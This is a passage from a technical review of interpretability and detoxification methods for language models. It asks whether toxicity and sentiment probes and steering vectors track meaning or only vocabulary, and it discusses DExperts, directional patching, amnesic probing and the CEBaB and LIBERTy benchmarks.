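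Goyal and colleagues also asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B about offensive words, such as the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful. With token-level steering, the model still explained the words much as before, but it censored or misspelled some of them. One answer kept only the first letter of a swear word. They describe this as the ideal outcome, because the model kept its knowledge while using fewer offensive words.

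An explanation of a swear word's history attacks nobody, so the steering had no hostility to remove, but it still changed the word. This is direct evidence of a lexical effect, although it rests on three questions and manual inspection. It doesn't show whether the same steering would also soften an attack.

### Evidence from clean hostility

An experiment that adds toxicity instead of removing it comes closer to separating the two effects. *ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) produced more than 6,000 synthetic chat dialogues about violence against women and girls. A language model labelled the perpetrators' messages that contained accusations, demands, threats or similar acts. The researchers then rewrote a sample of these messages using a difference-in-means vector built from toxic and clean online comments.

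When Lyu and colleagues left out the steering, the average Detoxify score fell from 0.144 to 0.038, but the ratings that language models gave the dialogues stayed about the same. They conclude that the vector mainly controls explicit toxic wording. One published example of an unsteered dialogue suggests why this is plausible. A man demands his partner's location and tells her to keep her phone on, without using a swear word. A classifier may score such controlling behaviour as harmless.

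However, the judges rated qualities such as coherence, realism and consistency of character, and nobody rated hostility. The vector could have made the messages more hostile without changing those ratings. Blind hostility ratings of the same steered and unsteered messages, with the profanity masked, would test this directly.

The most relevant test on implicit hate concerns a different method. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes the probabilities of the next word and leaves the activations alone, so it is not a steering vector. It combines the original model with an "expert" that has received extra training on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" that has received extra training on toxic ones:

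new probability ∝ original probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

Suppose the expert gives a swear word a probability of 0.001 and the anti-expert gives it 0.008. With α = 1.5, the formula multiplies the word's original probability by (1/8)^1.5, or about 0.04, before rescaling. If they give the word "lazy" probabilities of 0.010 and 0.012, the factor is about 0.76. The formula therefore suppresses a sentence that calls an ethnic group lazy much less than one with a swear word. These probabilities are invented, but they show how contrasting toxic with non-toxic comments could suppress profanity far more than stereotypes.

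*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tested DExperts on GPT-2 small with α = 1.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2% of the original model's continuations scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, compared with none of those generated with DExperts. It also used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups that contains implicit hate without slurs or swear words. On these prompts, 1.5% of the continuations with DExperts scored at least 0.5.

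Surana and colleagues interpret the difference as a weakness against implicit hate, but they can't establish this without a result for the original GPT-2 on ToxiGen, which they don't report. If GPT-2 also scored 1.5%, DExperts had no effect on the rate, whereas if it scored 15%, DExperts removed nine-tenths of the toxic continuations. The ToxiGen continuations were also longer, at up to 30 tokens instead of 20.

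The scoring is also uncertain because, as Surana and colleagues acknowledge, Perspective has difficulty with implicit toxicity. A continuation claiming that a group is poor because it doesn't value education might score well below 0.5 and count as safe. The true share of hateful continuations could therefore be much higher than 1.5%, with or without DExperts.

None of these studies runs the full four-cell test, and none tests a steering vector on ToxiGen or a similar collection of implicit hate. There is good evidence that detoxification vectors affect swear words, but these studies don't measure whether the vectors also reduce hostility, or by how much.

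### What detoxification can damage

A vector that removes words regardless of their use will also damage harmless text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues reported that older detoxification methods made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They traced the damage to spurious correlations in the toxicity datasets, which the methods had exploited.

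Welbl, Glaese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They also found that when a text still scored high for toxicity after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the score. Once a method has removed the obvious cases, false alarms may make up a larger share of the remaining high scores, so lowering scores further could mean removing more harmless text.

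The newer methods carry similar risks. Some of the directions that Duan and colleagues removed decode to words about sex and gender. In GPT-J, the second direction promotes "males" and "Females" along with sexual terms, and in OPT it promotes "male" and "female". Removing such directions could make the models worse at writing about women and men in neutral contexts. The first direction in GPT-2 Medium promotes "really" and "kinda" alongside swear words, which suggests that it partly represents informal speech.

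Perplexity on encyclopaedia articles would hardly reveal either kind of damage, because such articles contain little informal speech. A researcher can measure perplexity on harmless dialect text as well and compare the two changes:

extra damage = log(dialect perplexity after / before) − log(encyclopaedia perplexity after / before)

GloSS raised Mistral's perplexity on encyclopaedia text from 7.49 to 7.95, an increase of 0.06 in its natural logarithm. If, to use invented figures, perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English rose from 40 to 60, an increase of 0.41, the extra damage on the tweets would be 0.41 − 0.06 = 0.35.

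To test whether steering suppresses mentions of groups, evaluators can use the neutral and positive sentences from HateCheck as prompts. A model might continue "I live with two Muslims" by changing the subject or no longer mentioning the group. Judges can record how often this happens before and after steering. Tallini and colleagues note that general knowledge tests don't measure whether a method preserves demographic content, and that measuring this would require a dedicated benchmark. Their method uses a list of words, so they suggest deleting demographic terms from the list before steering.

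Quotation needs its own prompts because the correct output may contain both profanity and hostility. For example, a prompt could include a harassment report and ask the model to copy its abusive messages exactly. A steered model that changes the messages has damaged evidence, even if its toxicity score improves. The answers about swear words in the study by Goyal and colleagues suggest that this could happen. The researchers also warn that detoxification may remove non-violent profanity, and they recommend human review to prevent this.

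### Sentiment steering: judgements or adjectives

A sentiment vector raises the same question in a milder form. It might make a review express dislike of the film, or it might only replace "wonderful" with "terrible". Tallini and colleagues chose their prompts more carefully than usual, using the first eight tokens of 1,000 film reviews and keeping only openings without any word from a standard sentiment lexicon. Three base models continued each opening for 50 tokens while being steered from positive to negative. Because the prompts contained no sentiment words, any in the continuations came from the models.

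They compared the ordinary difference-in-means vector with their own method, LocUS. LocUS compiles about 140 words that best distinguish the two sets of training texts. It then finds the attention heads whose outputs it can reconstruct unusually well from the directions that promote these words, and steers only in those heads and along those directions. For film reviews, the words for the highest-ranking heads include "great", "wonderful" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier trained on single film-review sentences counted the positive continuations:

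| Model | No steering | Difference in means | LocUS | Perplexity, no steering | Perplexity, LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 25.4% | 0.9% | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 65.8% | 36.5% | 0.7% | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| Llama-8B | 67.5% | 31.8% | 11.9% | 8.5 | 13.6 |

On all three models, LocUS, which acts through vocabulary, worked better and reduced toxicity scores more than the ordinary vector, which uses the whole difference between the texts. We would expect this if the classifiers mostly respond to words. But most of the gain came from choosing the heads, so it may also be that steering in a few influential places works better than steering everywhere. Tallini and colleagues say that their method applies only where some lexical difference carries the property.

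Filtering the prompts doesn't separate words from judgement in the output, since the classifier responds to both. For example, one of the two published continuations describes a villain who is "so mean that he even kills a dog", which is a fact about the plot. It then judges the scene, calling it "unnecessary" and complaining that it added nothing to the story except "cheap shock value". A reader would still recognise the complaint with "unnecessary" and "cheap" masked, so at least in this example the negative judgement doesn't depend on the adjectives alone.

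The other continuation attacks an earlier episode of a series for its "stupidity and inanities". It then begins a new sentence with "But now, after watching this one" and reaches the length limit before giving a verdict on the current episode. That verdict might have been favourable, but a classifier would probably still call the text negative because of the words in the first part.

A stricter test can prompt the steered model for a decision as well as a description, with openings such as "Out of ten, I'd give this film" or "Next weekend I'm going to". Suppose the model writes "It's a dreadful, tedious film, and I've already bought tickets to see it again." The adjectives have changed, but the reviewer's behaviour still suggests enjoyment. Readers can judge such texts with the sentiment adjectives masked, and the adjectives can be counted separately with a word list.

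The prompts should again come from all four cells, for example "The film has a great cast and makes no use of it. Overall," and its three counterparts. A ban on positive adjectives replaces the swear-word ban. If the ban lowers the share of favourable judgements from 60% to 50% and the vector lowers it to 20%, the vector has changed opinions as well as adjectives. If both lower it to 50%, the vector has changed the share of favourable judgements no more than the ban has.

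## Deciding what a passed or failed test shows

Suppose a toxicity probe flags both "You're not welcome here, and you damn well know it" and the friendly "You're always welcome here, and you damn well know it". This failure could have several explanations. The most obvious is that the probe responds to "damn". It is also possible that the friendly sentence was labeled wrong, that the language model did not represent the difference between the sentences, or that the difference had not reached the token where the probe reads the activation.

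### Other reasons for a failed pair

To rule out wrong labels, new readers can relabel the failed pairs, mixed with an equal number of passed pairs so they can't guess which pairs failed. Rechecking only the failures would inflate the probe's score, because wrong labels among the passed pairs would go uncorrected.

A quick way to check whether the model can tell the sentences apart is to ask it whether each one is hostile. Correct answers show that it can, though perhaps only when the question prompts it to. Wrong answers are weaker evidence that it can't, because a model's activations can contain information about a negation that doesn't affect its answer.

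Training a second probe on some of the pairs and testing it on the rest is more direct. This adapts a method from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, in which Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took classifiers that had failed a difficult test, trained them further on a few examples from it, and measured their accuracy on both the original data and the difficult test. The last column below applies their reasoning to probes.

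| After the extra training | Conclusion about a classifier | Conclusion about a probe |
|---|---|---|
| The difficult test improves and the original accuracy holds | its training data lacked variety | the activation contained the difference, and the first probe missed it |
| Neither changes | the classifier can't handle the phenomenon | a linear probe can't find the difference at this token and layer, or there were too few pairs |
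| The original accuracy falls | the two datasets conflict | the pairs have a cue of their own, or a different definition of the label |

One test added "and false is not true" to sentences in a natural language inference task. After extra training on only 100 such examples, one classifier regained more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost. Extra training barely helped on misspelled text. On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but accuracy on the original data fell substantially. About 35% of the numerical reasoning examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these had the same label, so the classifier could succeed without doing any arithmetic. This is another reason to compare a second probe with a word-only baseline trained on the same pairs.

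Liu and colleagues changed the classifier itself, which could have learned something new from the extra examples. Fitting a second probe avoids this problem because it leaves the language model unchanged. If the second probe succeeds on unseen pairs, the model's activations already differed between the two texts in each pair.

The difference may also be at another token. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and measured how strongly it preferred the right word for one person's feelings about an invitation. They then replaced information from parts of the story with that from a version with the preferences reversed. Replacing it for the whole phrase, as in "John hates parties,", reduced the preference by 75%, compared with 38% for only the words before the comma and 37% for only the commas. When 22 irrelevant tokens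 followed each phrase, the full stops had 15% more influence than the phrases.

A probe on the last token of a long comment could miss information that the model stores at a comma in the middle. Fitting the second probe at several punctuation marks as well as the last token would reveal this.

Some failures are ordinary errors rather than signs that a probe relies on particular words. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) examined probes that identify the relation a text describes. The probes sometimes gave weight to words such as "bridge" that tend to occur with a relation, but only 5.3% to 7.7% of their errors aligned strongly with such cues. If a toxicity probe flags friendly sentences without swear words as often as friendly sentences with them, the swear words don't explain its errors.

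### What a passed test leaves open

Contrast sets have only negative predictive power, according to Gardner and colleagues. They can show that a classifier puts the boundary between labels in the wrong place, but they can't confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can write and label every text close to a pivot (the original text that was edited). Adding another edit can turn a passed set into a failed one, but never the reverse. The measured consistency is therefore an upper bound on how consistently the classifier is correct around those pivots. Ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

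If a probe passes all n independent pairs in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 pairs. This limit applies only to pairs of the same kind, so a test made of negation pairs doesn't show how often the probe fails on sarcasm.

A pass also means little if a word-only baseline does nearly as well. Showing that the cue word can no longer be decoded from the activation may not make the pass more convincing, because a word can apparently still influence an activation after its identity has become hard to recover. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for the input token did worse in the middle layers, the same layers where wording most often led to failures on two other tests.

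### Is combining "not" with "good" a shortcut?

A word-only classifier can't label "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" correctly, as the earlier proof showed. But suppose a model has a feature p for polarity, which is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and a feature m for negation, which is −1 if the sentence contains "not" and 1 otherwise. If the model also computes their product, a linear probe can use it:

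score = p × m

This probe labels all four sentences correctly. We could still call its method a shortcut, because it needs only two words and ignores how they relate, as the earlier pair about the scope of "not" shows:

| Sentence | p × m | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "The film that was advertised is not good." | −1 | unfavourable |
| "The film that was not advertised is good." | −1 | favourable |

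A polarity feature can also respond when nobody is expressing a judgement. Palit and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on positive superlatives, including those in names and factual statements. With such a feature, the product rule could label "We're not staying at the Best Western" as a complaint.

The opposing view is that "not good" gets its meaning from the combination of "not" and "good", just as any sentence's meaning depends on its words and how they fit together. A reader who ignored "not" would misunderstand the phrase. On this view, it makes no sense to demand that a probe handle negation without using the word that expresses it.

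The second view is right that the probe uses both "not" and "good", but it depends on the assumption that the probe combines them correctly. The product rule reverses the judgement wherever "not" appears, whereas a reader reverses only the part that "not" applies to. Pairs like the two in the table distinguish these two methods. A probe that fails them is using a shortcut based on a combination of words, even though it beats every word-only baseline. If it passes them with many adjectives and sentence structures, there is little reason to call its method a shortcut, though it may still fail on irony.

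### Information that the model contains and information that it uses

A successful probe shows that a classifier can decode information from the model's activations. Testing whether the model uses that information, meaning that its output depends on it, requires changing the activations. Decodable information may be enough for a monitor that flags hostile text, but steering requires a direction that the model uses.

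In one such test, Tigges and colleagues took 460 pairs of film-review phrases that Pythia-1.4b had classified correctly. They ran the model on one phrase but replaced the part of its activation along the sentiment direction with the corresponding part from the other phrase. With v as a direction of length one and h′ as the other phrase's activation, the change, known as directional patching, is:

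new h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

The table shows how often this reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative word. "Template" means simple film sentences like those used to find the directions.

| Direction | Template | Real review phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
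| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All the sentiment directions had far more effect than a random one, so the model uses at least part of what they contain. But the logistic-regression direction, an ordinary probe, reversed only about one in six predictions on real phrases. DAS did better partly because it is trained to find a direction that changes the output. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit or push activations outside their normal range. The percentages are also somewhat optimistic because they are the best across all layers.

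In a second test, they removed the DAS direction from every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b:

new h = h − (v·h)v

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* tested how well a model classified reviews after its sentiment direction was removed. The test used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction reduced it to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered it by 18 points.

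These results show that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents meaning rather than vocabulary. The review phrases in each pair contained different words, so a direction for positive words could also influence the model's verdict. A stricter experiment would patch between texts with the same vocabulary, such as "The premise is charming but the film fails miserably" and "The film is charming but the premise fails miserably". A direction that only recorded which words had occurred would have nearly the same value at the end of both texts, so exchanging those values should not change the verdict. If the verdict reversed, the direction would have to contain information about how the words combine.

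Palit and colleagues found the opposite pattern for toxicity. When they removed features that contributed only to the probe's score, the model's next word did not change. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time, but lowered the average probe score only from 102.5 to 101.8. They conclude that the model detects toxicity and chooses its next word through separate mechanisms.

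The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The features in the first group were chosen because they did not appear to contribute to the next word, so it is unsurprising that removing them left that word unchanged. Removing the features shared by both groups lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed the next word in 38% of cases. The next word after a toxic comment may also have little to do with toxicity. It would be better to measure the model's answer when asked whether the comment is hostile.

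### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing removes everything that linear probes can find about a property, then checks whether the model still does its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to the last layer of BERT, whose task is to predict words:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb.
2. Remove the probe's directions from all activations.
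3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until probes do hardly better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Measure how accurately BERT predicts words from the changed activations.
5. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
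|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes on BERT's last layer could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the more common label. Removing this information from that layer did not make word prediction worse, so BERT doesn't need it there to predict words. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer.

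Removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations did almost as much damage as removing the information about grammatical relations, so this result provides little evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The results for parts of speech are more convincing because removing random directions did much less damage.

Removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels for the property back to the model and retrained its final stage. For basic parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing labels were enough to explain the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

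The method is hard to apply to toxicity mainly because toxicity correlates with other properties, such as swearing. If a probe has learned to detect swear words, removing its directions removes information about swearing, which may explain any change in the model's behaviour. The test should therefore also include hostile sentences without swear words. If the model still classifies these as hostile after the removal, the removed directions were not necessary for that judgement.

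### Scoring explanations against edited reviews

Patching and removal change activations directly. Another approach is to change one concept in the text, measure how a classifier's output changes, and check whether an explanation method predicted that change. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for this, built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowd workers edited the reviews to make the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect in each text, and five rated the text from one to five stars.

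For a classifier f, the effect of an edit is:

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

If editing a review to say the food is bad lowers the probability of a favourable rating from 0.8 to 0.3, the effect is −0.5. An explanation method that predicts −0.2 is off by 0.3. Abraham and colleagues tested methods including TCAV, which trains a linear probe for a concept and calculates how sensitive the classifier is to changes along the probe's direction.

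Most methods did no better than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the required aspect labels and uses the classifier's output on that review as its prediction. Only two methods matched the best result on any of the three error measures. TCAV was not one of them, though it had less information than the baseline, which was given the intended change. A probe's direction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how the classifier's output changes when the text is edited.

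The human ratings also show whether a concept affects a classifier's ratings as much as it affects readers' ratings. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised readers' ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and BERT's by 1.90. The same change for service raised readers' ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42, so the effect of service on BERT's ratings was too large.

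Later benchmarks define the correct effect more strictly. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that human edits only approximate what the author would have written. They use a program that specifies how concepts influence one another, and GPT-4o turns the concept values into a text. When the program changes one concept, it updates every concept that depends on it, and GPT-4o writes a new text with the same persona and outline. The three datasets contain medical posts, job applications and simulated interviews about workplace violence, with 932 to 1,317 pairs each.

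The best method on the LIBERTy benchmark matched each text with a similar one that had the required concept value. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it ranked the effects of two changes correctly 74% of the time. A method that removes linear information about a concept had an error of 0.65 and ranked effects correctly 46% of the time on the one dataset where it applied. Explanations based on edits by language models had done best on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy their error was 0.55 and their ranking score was 49%. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editing, which improves their scores on CEBaB. LIBERTy has the opposite limitation, since its correct answers depend on an artificial set of causes and on GPT-4o's writing.

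*MIB* (2025) scores methods for locating variables inside a model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) consistently did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved the results in a later competition on the same benchmark. Removing everything that linear probes can find may therefore leave usable information behind.

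### Confounds that matched vocabulary cannot remove

Format and edit artifacts can remain after vocabulary is matched, and the earlier checks address both. Other confounds come from how texts are written, what they are about and how people judge them.

Odd wording can cause failures by itself. The phrase "and false is not true" is so strange that the classifiers' errors on it are weak evidence of how they handle ordinary negation, and 100 examples were enough to remove most of those errors. Natural edits are often large. In CEBaB, the distances between originals and edits clustered around 0.28 and 0.77 on a normalised scale, so keeping every other word the same may force writers into awkward sentences. Besides applying Sood's perplexity check, a researcher can split the pairs by which text has the higher perplexity. If a probe gets 95% right when the hostile text is the odder one and 60%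 when the friendly text is, oddness accounts for some of its success.

If both texts in a pair are about politics and the topic adds the same amount to both scores, pair accuracy stays the same, but contrast consistency may fall because both scores may end up past the threshold. Topic can also become part of the concept direction. In Palit and colleagues' truthfulness probe, one of the most informative features responded to names of cities and countries, because many false statements in the data concerned geography. Holding out whole topics during training and reporting the lowest accuracy among them limits how much a familiar topic can help the probe.

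The same words can get a different label depending on who says them, as when people use a reclaimed slur about themselves. The speaker's identity is also difficult to vary alone. In LIBERTy's job applications, for example, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience. For a toxicity test, annotators can label each text twice, with a different one-line description of the speaker each time. The share of labels that change estimates how many errors could come from not knowing who is speaking.

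Context outside the text also affects labels. In the tweet study described in the background section, showing annotators the conversation lowered the share labelled abusive by 8 percentage points, so at least about 640 of the 8,018 tweets changed label. A probe that perfectly reproduced the labels made without context would get at least that many wrong when scored against the labels made with context. Labelling a sample of a new dataset with and without context gives a similar bound.

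Readers may also disagree even when they have the same information. In CEBaB, 12% of texts had no star rating chosen by at least three of the five readers. For single aspects, the share without a majority was only 1% to 2%, partly because readers had three options instead of five. Abraham and colleagues put every group containing a text without a majority rating into the training set. This makes test scores easier to interpret but leaves the most ambiguous reviews out of the test.

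A researcher can instead keep the votes and calculate the highest possible agreement with individual readers. Suppose that, out of 100 texts, all five readers agree on 60, four agree on 25, and three agree on 15. A probe that always gives the majority label agrees with a randomly chosen reader 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 89% of the time. No probe can do better on these votes, so a probe with 85% agreement is only four points below the maximum.

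### From results to conclusions

A test result can support a modest claim without supporting a stronger one. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent the outcomes of options before choosing, lists a cautious interpretation beside each probe result. Its linear probes identified the model's choice almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00, but it concludes only that "some information is accessible to probes". The table below gives similarly cautious interpretations for toxicity and sentiment probes.

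| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on ordinary held-out texts, with no matched pairs | The activations predict the label. The probe may be using words, meaning or both. |
| The probe fails matched-vocabulary pairs with reliable labels, its errors follow the cue word, and a second probe at the same token beats the word-only baseline | The first probe has a lexical shortcut, although the model represents more than the cue. |
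| Both probes fail at one token, but the second succeeds at another | The first token was a poor place to read the activation. |
| Both probes fail at every token and layer tested | There is no evidence of a linear representation of the difference. The model may still represent it in another form. |
| The probe passes, and so does a word-only baseline trained on the same pairs | The pairs can't separate words from meaning. |
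| The probe passes, and the baseline is close to guessing | The probe uses more than single words for the phenomena tested. Other shortcuts remain possible. |
| The probe passes "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", but fails when "not" applies to something else | The probe combines the words without following the grammar. |
| Pair accuracy is high, but contrast consistency is low | The probe registers the concept, but a cue, topic or badly chosen threshold affects its decisions. |
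| The probe passes, but removing its direction doesn't change the output | The information is decodable. There is no evidence that the model needs this direction for that output. |
| Patching between texts with the same vocabulary changes the output, and a random direction does not | The model uses information in that direction about how words combine, at least for that task. |
| Most errors occur where readers disagree or lack context | The labels are too uncertain to blame the probe. |
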